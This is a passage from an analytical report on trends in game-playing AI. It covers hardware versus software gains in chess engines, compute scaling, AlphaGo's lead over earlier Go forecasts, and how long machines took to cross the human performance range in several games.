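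Results are more lopsided when old engines get modern hardware or extra thinking time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports a match between the 1990s engine Rebel 6 and a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how large the gap was. Regan reports a 2014 test in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times as fast. *The future of computer chess* (mclane, syzygy and jefk, 2025), a thread on the forum TalkChess, discusses a match in which Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, had a thousand times as much thinking time as a 2020 version of Stockfish on the same computer. Stockfish still won easily. syzygy estimated that a single processor core had become less than ten times faster over those fifteen years.

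These results show that software improved enormously, but they also give some support to Christiano's idea of adaptation. Stockfish 8's advantage shrank on the slowest computers Hippke considered, which were from the 1980s. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor, although it gains slightly more from extra compute on fast machines. Grace's data on logic puzzles show a similar pattern on one measure. Problems that had taken more than 100 seconds took about an eighth as long two years later, while those that had taken less than a second took 1.5 times as long. Another measure of the same competitions did not show this pattern. The chess tests don't show how large the effect is, because none of them used the same two engines in both of Christiano's matches.

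Software progress is also hard to separate from hardware progress, because better computers help programmers write better software. Several posters in the TalkChess thread argued that early machines had too little memory for most of the new ideas. In a later part of *The future of computer chess* (Blass, mclane and jkominek, 2025), jkominek pointed out that Stockfish's developers use what is effectively a supercomputer to build an engine for phones and laptops. They test whether each small change helps by having the engine play huge numbers of fast games. Neural networks make the problem worse, because a network may run on a cheap computer yet have needed training that no computer of the 1990s could have carried out.

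For recent chess, Hippke estimated that software accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the gain between 2013 and 2021. The estimate used versions of Stockfish from those years and typical home processors of each date. It is higher than Grace's range, as expected, because extra compute added fewer rating points by then. Software would not necessarily have kept improving at the same pace if hardware had stopped improving, since programmers would have had less compute for testing.

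### Compute in chess, Go and three practical fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the largest estimate of compute's importance. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, is not the Thompson who created Belle. He, Ge and Manso compiled records of performance and compute in five fields, and fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of compute in each.

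| Field | Measure | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Temperature error, °F | −0.33 | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil drilling at BP | Share of wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

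Ten times the compute is about 3.3 doublings, so the figures for the two games are equivalent to 73 and 74 points per doubling. The chess figure fits the rule of thumb that programmers already used. Compute in chess grew by 38 percent a year, which at this rate would add about 34 points a year, and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year.

That would leave almost no progress for algorithms to explain, which is hard to reconcile with the match between Fruit and Stockfish. The likely explanation is that hardware and software improved together. Suppose each added 17 rating points a year while compute grew by 38 percent a year. A graph of rating against compute would still show a gain of about 240 points for a tenfold increase in compute, so compute would appear to explain all the progress even though half came from software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where compute's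 contribution implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Their 88 percent is therefore better read as the share of progress that correlated with compute than as the share that hardware would have produced alone.

Thompson and colleagues have evidence that compute causes some of the improvement. Weather forecasters, for example, test the value of a faster computer by letting a model run for two hours instead of one. But forecasting has also gained satellites and better models since the 1970s. The protein result is based on only five programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold that worked in very different ways. The oil result comes from a single company, because they dropped two other companies for lack of data and a third whose figures looked unreliable.

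In Go, compute explains only half the variation, and individual programs typically lie about 400 rating points from the line, against 180 in chess. Some of this scatter comes from the ratings, which the study inferred from opponents' ranks and handicap stones. Some probably comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006 and made Go programs much stronger. The method also uses extra processors well, so it increased the gain from adding hardware. A new algorithm can therefore change the slope of the line, b, as well as its starting point, a. A forecaster who estimated the slope before such a change would have the wrong value for the years after it.

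### Effort as a third input

How fast programs improve depends partly on how much work people put into writing them and how much they spend on computers. Both can change much faster than hardware or algorithms normally do. Simon blamed a shortage of researchers for the failure of his 1957 chess forecast, whereas in Go the effort increased.

When Grace surveyed the field in 2013, individuals or pairs were developing most of the well-known Go programs, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi. University groups had built others, such as MoGo and Fuego. With these small teams, programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, then put far more people and hardware into the problem, and its 2016 paper on AlphaGo had twenty authors.

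Spending more on hardware has the quickest effect. Suppose a company spends a hundred times as much on computers as earlier teams did. That is 6.6 doublings, which adds about 465 points at 70 points per doubling. If ordinary improvements in hardware add 35 points a year, the company gains more than 13 years of such progress at once, without any new ideas. The gain would be smaller if the program made poor use of many processors or had already reached the point where each doubling adds less.

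Thompson and colleagues found bursts of spending in both chess and Go. The cost of the computers used for chess peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. In Go it peaked in 2008, when MoGo's developers ran their program on supercomputers, and again when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In each case someone saw a chance of beating a strong professional and was willing to pay for it. Spending may therefore jump when a milestone comes within reach, and a forecast that extends the earlier trend will then give a date that is too late. Such a jump can't continue for long, because the next hundredfold increase would cost a hundred times as much again.

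More programmers may also speed up progress, but their effect is harder to measure. Robert Houdart wrote Houdini, the top chess engine of 2013, by himself, but he said he relied on two open-source engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT, and on volunteers who sent in difficult positions and donated hardware. Counting only Houdart would miss most of the effort behind Houdini. Grace looked for a burst of progress from this kind of sharing and found none in the ratings up to 2013, but Stockfish's later gains suggest that 2013 was too early to judge.

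Forecasters who extend a trend from past results assume that effort will keep growing as it did before. This was fairly safe for the home-computer programs on the Swedish list, whose developers competed in a small and stable market, but much less safe for Go, where all the past results came from a few small teams that one large company could outspend.

### Ratings, win rates and the appearance of progress

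Even with steady hardware, algorithms and effort, progress can look fast or slow depending on how it is measured. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, distinguish measures with an upper limit from those that can keep rising. A win rate can't exceed 100 percent, but an Elo rating has no built-in limit because it measures the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, and odds can grow from 10:1 to 1,000:1 and beyond.

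If each doubling of compute adds 70 rating points, it multiplies a program's odds against a given opponent by about 1.5. The table below applies this to a program that improves steadily and a human champion whose strength stays the same.

| Doublings of compute before or after drawing level | Program's rating lead | Program's expected score against the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 before | −700 | 1.7% |
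| 5 before | −350 | 11.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5 after | 350 | 88.2% |
| 10 after | 700 | 98.3% |
| 15 after | 1,050 | 99.8% |

The rating rises by 350 points in every row, but the results against the champion barely change at first, then improve suddenly, and then barely change again. Chess reached this last stage years ago. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so further progress in engines has no visible effect on games against people.

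The choice of measure also affects whether a developer with less compute appears to catch up. Suppose two developers start with programs at the human champion's level. The first doubles its compute every year and the second every two years. After 20 years, their programs are rated 1,400 and 700 points above the champion, and score 99.97 and 98.3 percent against players of the champion's strength. The two programs are nearly equal in results against people, but the first would score 98.3 percent against the second, and its rating lead would still be growing by 35 points a year.

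Fogelson and colleagues turn this into a general test by asking whether the gap between two developers disappears in the long run when both increase their compute exponentially, one faster than the other. The gap disappears on any measure with an upper limit, because both developers approach that limit. It keeps widening on a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, as Elo does in the formula above.

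However, Elo ratings don't always follow the formula. Draws can hold them down, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* found that ratings eventually stopped rising as a trained program received more compute to choose its moves. Whether an unlimited scale is more useful also depends on the purpose. Chess engines have been good enough for many years for someone who wants a sparring partner stronger than any human. But a programmer trying to win the next computer championship needs to know about a 50-point lead over the best rival, which a score of nearly 100 percent against grandmasters doesn't show.

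## How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Chess programs reached Kasparov's level close to the date their earlier progress implied. Go is harder to judge because nobody kept a continuous rating list for Go programs. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and Silver and Hassabis announced the win in *AlphaGo* (2016) on 27 January. An improved version beat Lee Sedol that March. How surprising this was depends on what a forecaster could have known before the January announcement.

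### The Go record before 2016

Much of the early evidence on Go programs comes from handicap games. Until 2000, the winner of the yearly Ing Cup for Go programs played young trainee professionals, rated about 6 dan, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that programs gained a little under one stone a year in these games. Progress was uneven, as the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year and at another time did not change for three years. On the KGS Go Server, which ranks programs by their results against people, a version of Zen gained close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013.

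The figure of one stone a year for three decades comes from combining these records, and the older ones are weak evidence. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that early programs had no proper ratings because they seldom entered human tournaments.

According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Monte Carlo tree search then let programs use the extra speed. The original method judged a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end. A program of this type gained about 100 rating points from each doubling of compute, though the gain shrank as the program grew stronger. A decade after Deep Blue's win, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players.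 In July 2014, *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto) still presented randomness as the way programs might finally master the game.

Programmers began trying neural networks late in 2014, when two research groups trained networks to predict the moves of strong players and let them play without any search. One network won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, and the other won 12 percent against the slightly weaker Fuego. Four of the people who later wrote the AlphaGo paper had built the network that played Pachi, so DeepMind's interest in Go was public knowledge by 2015.

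The networks soon helped other programs too. Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the Lee Sedol match began, describes a burst of progress after several slower years. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three dan higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks. Yamashita's *2015 CGF Open* (2015) reports that a new program called nlp, which always played its network's first choice, came third at a Japanese tournament that ended the day before AlphaGo first played Fan Hui.

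To predict from this record when programs would catch up with the champion, a forecaster needed to know how many stones behind the best program was. computer-go.info counts an amateur rank as one stone and a professional rank as a third of a stone, which makes a 9-dan professional equal to a hypothetical 9-dan amateur. The 2015 version of Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS, three stones below that level. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up in 2018.

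Crazy Stone's 2013 win over Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap gives a similar answer, since that gap would have closed in 2017 if programs gained one stone a year. A single win is weak evidence of the right handicap, and Lee Sedol in 2016 was probably stronger than Ishida in 2013. Still, anyone who extended the trend in stones would have predicted a program's win over the champion only a year or two late.

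### Forecasts of when Go would fall

The most pessimistic forecast came soon after Deep Blue's win. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), adding that it might take even longer. Hut said a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. A Taiwanese foundation had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer was due to expire in 2000.

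The technical argument for pessimism was that Deep Blue's method would not transfer to Go. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". The newspaper estimated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. This was a good argument against searching Go the way Deep Blue searched chess, but not a reason to expect that finding another method would take a hundred years.

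At the end of 1997, three trainees each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone handicap, and Handtalk won two of the three games. That put it at about 6 kyu, or 14 stones below a top professional on computer-go.info's scale. If programs had gained one stone a year, they would have closed the gap in 2011, five years earlier than they did. Programs may have been a little weaker in even games than these large-handicap results implied, but this rough estimate is still far closer than Hut's.

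| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast date | Error, counting from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | About 2097, perhaps later | About 81 years too late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | 2020 at the latest | Correct |

Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in program strength and found that it would reach the best human level in four years. Coulom, who created Crazy Stone and helped pioneer Monte Carlo tree search, told Wired that it would probably take about a decade. Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage it would take at most five years.

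Bostrom, a philosopher, started from almost the same trend as Yamashita. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and, at that rate, might beat the world champion in about a decade. On computer-go.info's scale, programs were only three or four stones behind the champion. Counting each professional rank as a full stone would produce Bostrom's figure, because a 6-dan amateur program would then have ten ranks to climb, one amateur and nine professional. The same rate of improvement can therefore give 2018 or 2024, depending on how a forecaster converts professional ranks into amateur ones.

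Silver and colleagues cited three works for the belief that a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Two date from 2000 and 2002, when that forecast would have been right. The third was the 2014 Wired article.

Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts from before the match, and argued that claims that experts were generally surprised relied on a few selected opinions. He and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. Most specialists at a game-AI gathering about a year earlier had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

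The same caution applies to the successful forecasts. Brundage mentioned Yamashita's forecast of 2015 after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, when the forecast already looked good. He also noted that repeating the calculation a year before the match would probably have given a later date, because programs' ranks had been rising more slowly. The choice of milestone also matters a little. If the milestone is beating the world's top-ranked player, AlphaGo reached it by beating Ke Jie in May 2017, the date given in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Yamashita's forecast would then have been two years early instead of one, and Bostrom's seven years late instead of eight.

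### AlphaGo's hardware study

AlphaGo's lead may have come partly from DeepMind's computers and partly from its methods. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo at two seconds per move on machines of very different sizes. The table compares some of the results with the rating of 1929 they gave Crazy Stone, the best earlier program they tested. The last column counts 200 rating points, slightly less than one amateur dan (230 points), as a year of earlier progress.

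| Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 | 252 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 | 809 | 4.0 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 | 961 | 4.8 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 1,211 | 6.1 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 1,239 | 6.2 |

Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by 987 points, from strong amateur to professional level. Brundage noted that the smallest version was only about one dan better than Crazy Stone and perhaps no better than the newest Zen. He concluded that it was unclear how much better AlphaGo was than earlier programs on equal hardware.

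But more than half of the 987 points came from adding a second graphics processor. With only one, AlphaGo's two large networks had to share it, which probably explains why that version did so badly. Having two graphics processors was not unusual in 2015, and with them AlphaGo was already 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Increasing the number from 2 to 280 (about seven doublings) added another 430 points, or about 60 per doubling.

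Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, is also evidence against hardware as the main explanation. Its largest version reached only 5 dan with 64 graphics processors, eight times as many as AlphaGo used on a single machine, though it had fewer ordinary processors. Nobody ran the two programs on identical machines, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the difference in strength came mostly from how their developers designed and trained them.

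A further experiment gives a rough idea of which methods mattered. On the same 48-processor machine, Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and measured its rating again:

- With no neural networks, using only tree search and quick simulated games, it fell to 1457, well below Crazy Stone.
- With the network that suggests moves, but not the one that estimates who will win, it reached 2416.
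- With both networks, it reached 2890.

The network that suggested moves put AlphaGo 487 points above Crazy Stone, and the second network, DeepMind's main new idea, added another 474. So about half of AlphaGo's lead on a single machine came from a technique that other groups were already using. DeepMind's version was much better, though. It predicted 57 percent of expert moves, compared with 44 percent for the best network published by another group.

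### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Brundage argued more broadly that a result like AlphaGo's should be compared with the inputs behind it. He proposed tracking several states of the art at once, such as the best performance by a small team with a modest computer and the best by a large team with a huge one. Crazy Stone and AlphaGo belonged to different categories, so much of the apparent jump between them could have come from a large team with a huge computer working on Go for the first time.

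In addition to the hardware AlphaGo played on, DeepMind used 50 graphics processors to train the program's networks for about three weeks, then for a day of self-play, then for another week. A hobbyist with one such processor would have needed about four years for the same training. The hardware study doesn't show how well AlphaGo would have played with less training.

Brundage's second adjustment was for data. AlphaGo was trained on about 160,000 human games from KGS, and at the time nobody knew how much its strength depended on them. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only from self-play. Within 24 hours of training, it was beating a network of the same design trained on human games. Human data may have helped DeepMind reach professional level sooner,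 but AlphaGo Zero's strength did not depend on it.

The third adjustment was for effort. Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while one or two worked on Go at Facebook. Several of DeepMind's researchers also knew Go and computer Go well, and used that knowledge in their design. We should expect a large expert team to progress faster than one or two people, so AlphaGo's success is weaker evidence that its methods were revolutionary.

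These adjustments change how impressive the method looks, but they do less to excuse a forecast that was too late, because anyone predicting a date in 2014 also had to predict how much a large company would spend. Some of the specialists Brundage mentioned had foreseen that possibility, but a trend based on small teams could not show when it would happen. Brundage himself judged that the win over Fan Hui came perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

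Brundage then made his own extrapolation. AlphaGo had only two seconds per move in DeepMind's study but would have closer to five minutes against Lee Sedol, about 150 times as long. Brundage extended the line relating graphics processors to ratings by the same factor and got a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. This implies a gain of about 46 points per doubling from the largest version in the study, slightly less than the 54 points per doubling that AlphaGo had gained between 8 and 280 graphics processors.

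This was a reasonable way to use the published figures, and Brundage warned that DeepMind would also be improving the program. The version that played Lee Sedol had larger networks and longer training than the one that had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier, and it learned to judge positions from games between full copies of AlphaGo. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives it a rating of 3739 at only five seconds per move, 595 points above the earlier version.

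### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the size of the jump

The argument about AlphaGo's lead resumed in September 2021, in a debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo clearly "broke trends on Go performance" despite containing little innovation relative to earlier AI (quoted on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*). Christiano thought people had exaggerated the break, partly because they gave too much weight to one expert's bad forecast.

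Christiano first measured AlphaGo's lead in handicap stones. Go programs had reached about 4 or 5 dan in 2012 and had been gaining a stone a year. He estimated that the best later version of AlphaGo was seven to ten stones ahead of that trend and that greater compute explained about three of those stones, which left it roughly six years ahead.

He then repeated the calculation in Elo points. DeepMind had equated one stone with 230 points, and he put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. He placed the later system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

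3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

About five years had passed, so the system was 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for more powerful hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps, which left seven to nine years. On reflection, his best guess was about ten years, which he acknowledged was a lot more than five.

He called the later system AlphaZero, but the figure he relied on shows AlphaGo Zero, with a rating of 5,185. AlphaZero was a separate, more general program that DeepMind introduced in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. He got only the name wrong, since AlphaGo Zero's rating gives the gap of about 3,200 points.

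The starting date matters more. The older program in the figure is Crazy Stone, whose rating of 1929 comes from the original AlphaGo paper. Silver and colleagues tested the 2015 version, not one from 2012, so the gap of 3,256 points opened in about two years instead of five. At 200 points a year, AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years ahead of trend, or 12 after Christiano's deduction for hardware.

His allowance for self-play has the opposite effect. A program rated mainly on games against its own earlier versions may have learned to exploit their particular weaknesses, which would make the gap look larger than it would against other opponents. DeepMind's researchers included the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Those matches constrain the ratings of the two earliest versions much more than that of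 AlphaGo Zero, which neither man played.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He argued that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back could keep trying other measures until one made the jump look predictable. He also asked whether professional ranks were close together in rating points or only in stones. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of rating points, and that the graph showing progress of a stone a year dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The graph actually dates from December 2013, when Katja Grace's report came out.

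The reply answers part of the objection, since nobody could have chosen the graph to make AlphaGo look ordinary. But the graph ends in 2013, and Christiano had to decide in 2021 how many stones AlphaGo's later gains were worth. His estimate rose from about six years to about ten when he switched from stones to Elo, so Yudkowsky was right that the choice of measure affected the answer.

The two measures differ most on the gap between the best amateur-level programs and the weakest professionals. Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, was rated 2908, or 979 points above Crazy Stone, which is more than four stones at DeepMind's rate. On computer-go.info's scale, he was only two-thirds of a stone stronger than Crazy Stone. Lee Sedol was about two and a half stones stronger than Fan Hui on both scales.

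Either scale could be wrong. Yudkowsky suspected that programs had earned their amateur ranks under favourable conditions, such as fast games, which would make the gap in ranks too small. The programs in DeepMind's tournament had only five seconds per move, so their ratings may be too low compared with those of people who earned theirs in long games. Even with a four-stone handicap, Crazy Stone rated 382 points below Fan Hui in the tournament, which implies about a 10 percent chance of beating him. Yet an older version had beaten Ishida, a 9-dan professional, with the same handicap. That could have been luck, but it suggests that the gap in ratings is somewhat too large.

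### The date of the win and the strength that followed

Measured in stones, the trend from Crazy Stone's 6 dan reaches a top professional in about 2018, so AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about two years early. On the Elo scale, Crazy Stone was some 1,570 points below Lee Sedol, or nearly eight years of progress, so the win came about seven years early. The true figure probably lies between these. A forecaster working before January 2016 would have leaned towards 2018, because DeepMind had not yet published the Elo ratings. These estimates don't cover how much stronger AlphaGo became over the next year and a half.

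Later versions of AlphaGo were further above trend on either measure. *Truth from Zero* (2017) pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points higher than those of the best humans. However, much of that lead is based on games between programs. A more cautious estimate can start from games against people. In January 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. If its lead had been 500 points or less, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of winning all 60. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11, which corresponds to about 360 points more.

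Together these results put AlphaGo Zero at least 860 points above the best professionals, if rating differences add up as the Elo formula assumes. The table combines that minimum with the two estimates of how far Crazy Stone was below those professionals. The ranks row treats 230 points as one stone and assumes one stone of progress a year, while the Elo row assumes 200 points a year. Both rows subtract the time that had passed since DeepMind rated Crazy Stone in 2015, and neither deducts anything for hardware.

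| Measure of the gap between Crazy Stone and top professionals | Years ahead of trend, win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Years ahead of trend, AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks, 3 stones | About 2 | At least 4 |
| Elo, about 1,570 points | About 7 | At least 10, or 14 from its published rating |

AlphaGo made this progress over several versions. Its published rating rose from 3,144 in October 2015 to 3,739 in March 2016, 4,858 in January 2017 and 5,185 that October, which is about 1,000 points a year, five times the earlier rate. A little over half of the rise came with AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, whereas the version that beat Lee Sedol had used 48, so the gains did not come from using ever more hardware to play. The progress was a large jump compared with the programs that everyone else could see, though an observer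 who saw only DeepMind's own versions might have described it as fast but fairly steady.

Other programs soon reached professional strength too. According to computer-go.info, Zen and a program called CGI each won both of their even games against the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-hsun in July 2017. That is close to the date implied by the old trend of one stone a year, although by then the programs' developers could also use the methods DeepMind had published.

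## How long machines stay within the human range in different games

In October 2015 AlphaGo was still weaker than the best professionals, and two years later AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any of them. Chess machines took much longer to overtake the best players. The human range is the span of strength from a human beginner to the best human player. The crossing time is the number of years machines take to pass through that range, or through a stated part of it:

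crossing time = width of the range / rate of improvement

The width and the rate must use the same unit, such as rating points and rating points per year.

### A band around the champion

Take a band that runs from 200 rating points below the champion to 200 points above. A machine entering this band should score 0.24 against the champion, and one leaving it should score 0.76, so this is roughly the period in which either side could win a match. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year, and Christiano put the earlier rate in Go at about 200:

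- Chess: 400 / 50 = 8 years
- Go: 400 / 200 = 2 years

Later versions of AlphaGo gained about 1,000 points a year, which would take a program through the band in about five months.

The chess figure is fairly close to what happened. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik by the same score in 2006, so top players and machines were competitive with each other for about ten years. This period may have been longer than the formula suggests because Deep Blue was well ahead of the ordinary computers that followed it.

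The band is equally wide in both games, so the difference in time comes entirely from the rate of progress. Go programs crossed the top of the human range much faster than chess programs, but needed about as long for the whole range. In chess, that range runs from about 800 to Kasparov's 2851, or some 2,050 points, which takes 41 years at 50 points a year. In Go, it covers about 38 ranks on computer-go.info's scale, from 30 kyu to a top professional, which takes 38 years at one rank a year.

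This happens because a Go rank spans more rating points at higher levels. The European Go Federation's expected scores imply a gap of about 40 points on the chess scale between neighbouring ranks near beginner level, and about 190 between a 6 dan and a 7 dan. A program that climbs one rank a year therefore gains about 40 points a year when it is weak and 190 when it is strong. A forecaster who measured the rate among weak programs would have expected strong programs to take ten years to cross the 400-point band, instead of about two.

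### Crossing times for the whole range

AI Impacts estimated how long machines took to cross the full human range in chess and Go. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives its estimate for checkers, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives one for naming the objects in photographs. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, by AI Impacts researcher Rick Korzekwa (2020), covers a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time.

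| Task | Start | End | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program rated about 800 | 2006, Rybka rated 2902 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987, programs already better than beginners | 2017, AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | About 1956, Arthur Samuel's program appears on television | 1994, Chinook wins the man-machine title | About 38 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, programs can beat new players | 2018, AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 years, to high professional level |
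| ImageNet | 2012, AlexNet beats a typical untrained person | 2015, ResNet beats a trained person | 3 years |

Many of these dates are uncertain. The start of the chess range comes from Moravec's graph, and AI Impacts could not find the data behind it. A similar graph by Coles, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is more certain, though using Deep Blue's win in 1997 would make the range 40 years instead of 49.

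For Go, AI Impacts relied on informed guesses from David Fotland and a Go wiki about early programs. The first Go program dates from 1968 and its strength is unknown, so machines could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years to cross the human range.

In draughts, the dates when programs entered and left the human range are both uncertain. Nobody knows how well Samuel's program played on television, but it was clearly better than a beginner by 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut state champion four years later. Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. That suggests Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but not that it was better. AI Impacts puts the minimum time to cross the human range at 33 years.

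Both StarCraft dates are even less well supported. The 1998 date rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it refers to the original game, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar played the sequel. AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional known as MaNa, who finished about 13th in that year's main circuit. Many observers complained that it had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines this dispute. In 2019 AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 players on the game's European servers, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. That is roughly the top 135, so some people were probably still stronger.

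The ImageNet time is short largely because of how AI Impacts defined the range. The lower end is the median score of five AI Impacts staff and friends, which was 81 percent correct within five guesses. The upper end is the score of the better of two trained annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1 percent. Hardly anyone practises this task, so no champion has shown how well a person could do it. The "beginners" had also been recognising objects all their lives, while a chess beginner has only just learned the rules. The two ends are so close together that even moderate progress would cross the range quickly.

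### From the first professional to the champion

The public is often most interested in the top of the human range. In chess, eight and a half years passed between Deep Thought's win over the grandmaster Bent Larsen and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. In Go, five months passed between AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

Programs crossed the human range faster in Go than in chess entirely because they improved faster, since the distance in Go was greater. Deep Thought's rating of 2552 in 1990 was about 300 points below Kasparov's later record, a gap that takes six years to close at 50 points a year. Fan Hui was about 590 points below Lee Sedol. At the old Go rate of 200 points a year, programs would have needed three years to close that gap, but DeepMind raised AlphaGo's rating by 595 points in five months.

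A forecaster who heard in January 2016 about Fan Hui's defeat and used chess as a guide would have expected machines to beat the best Go players in about the spring of 2024, eight years too late. Using Go's own earlier rate of progress, the forecaster would have predicted late 2018, about two and a half years too late.

The chess interval is also longer because the two starting points differ. Larsen lost a single game, which a much weaker machine can sometimes win. Fan Hui lost all five formal games of a match, so AlphaGo was already the stronger player when people outside DeepMind first heard of it.

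### Yudkowsky's narrow range and Grace's decades

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written during the Lee Sedol match, presents AlphaGo's quick rise as an example of a general pattern. Yudkowsky argued that human-level ability is a small part of the range of possible ability, so an AI will usually be either much weaker or much stronger than people. He wrote that the time when AIs were about as good as the best Go players "was a week in late January." He argued that an AI will pass through the human range especially fast if plenty of computing power is already available when a better method is found.

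As a rough check, DeepMind's later ratings show AlphaGo gaining about 27 points a week between its two matches. If it improved steadily, it drew level with Lee Sedol in early January, so Yudkowsky's date was a good guess. But a week's gain would have raised its expected score only from 0.48 to 0.52, and crossing the 400-point band would have taken about 15 weeks.

Yudkowsky became less sure after Lee Sedol won the fourth game. He added a note saying the "Kasparov Window" might be wider than he had thought. By this he meant the period when a machine is superhuman in some ways but still has flaws a person can learn to exploit.

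Brundage also saw DeepMind's hardware study as some evidence that the human range is narrow, since larger computers alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He suggested that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken the same methods straight from amateur to superhuman strength, with almost no time in between.

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that human brains are almost identical compared with the brains of other animals, so the gap in general intelligence between the least able person and Einstein should be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. An AI that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might then pass the top almost at once.

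AI Impacts rejected the argument from similar brains in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. Its main objection, given in *The range of human intelligence*, is that harmful new mutations appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people will differ in ability however hard it is to design a better brain. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as a mediocre runner. This is a good reply to the argument, but it doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly. AI Impacts accepts that we can learn little about the speed of AI progress from human variation alone.

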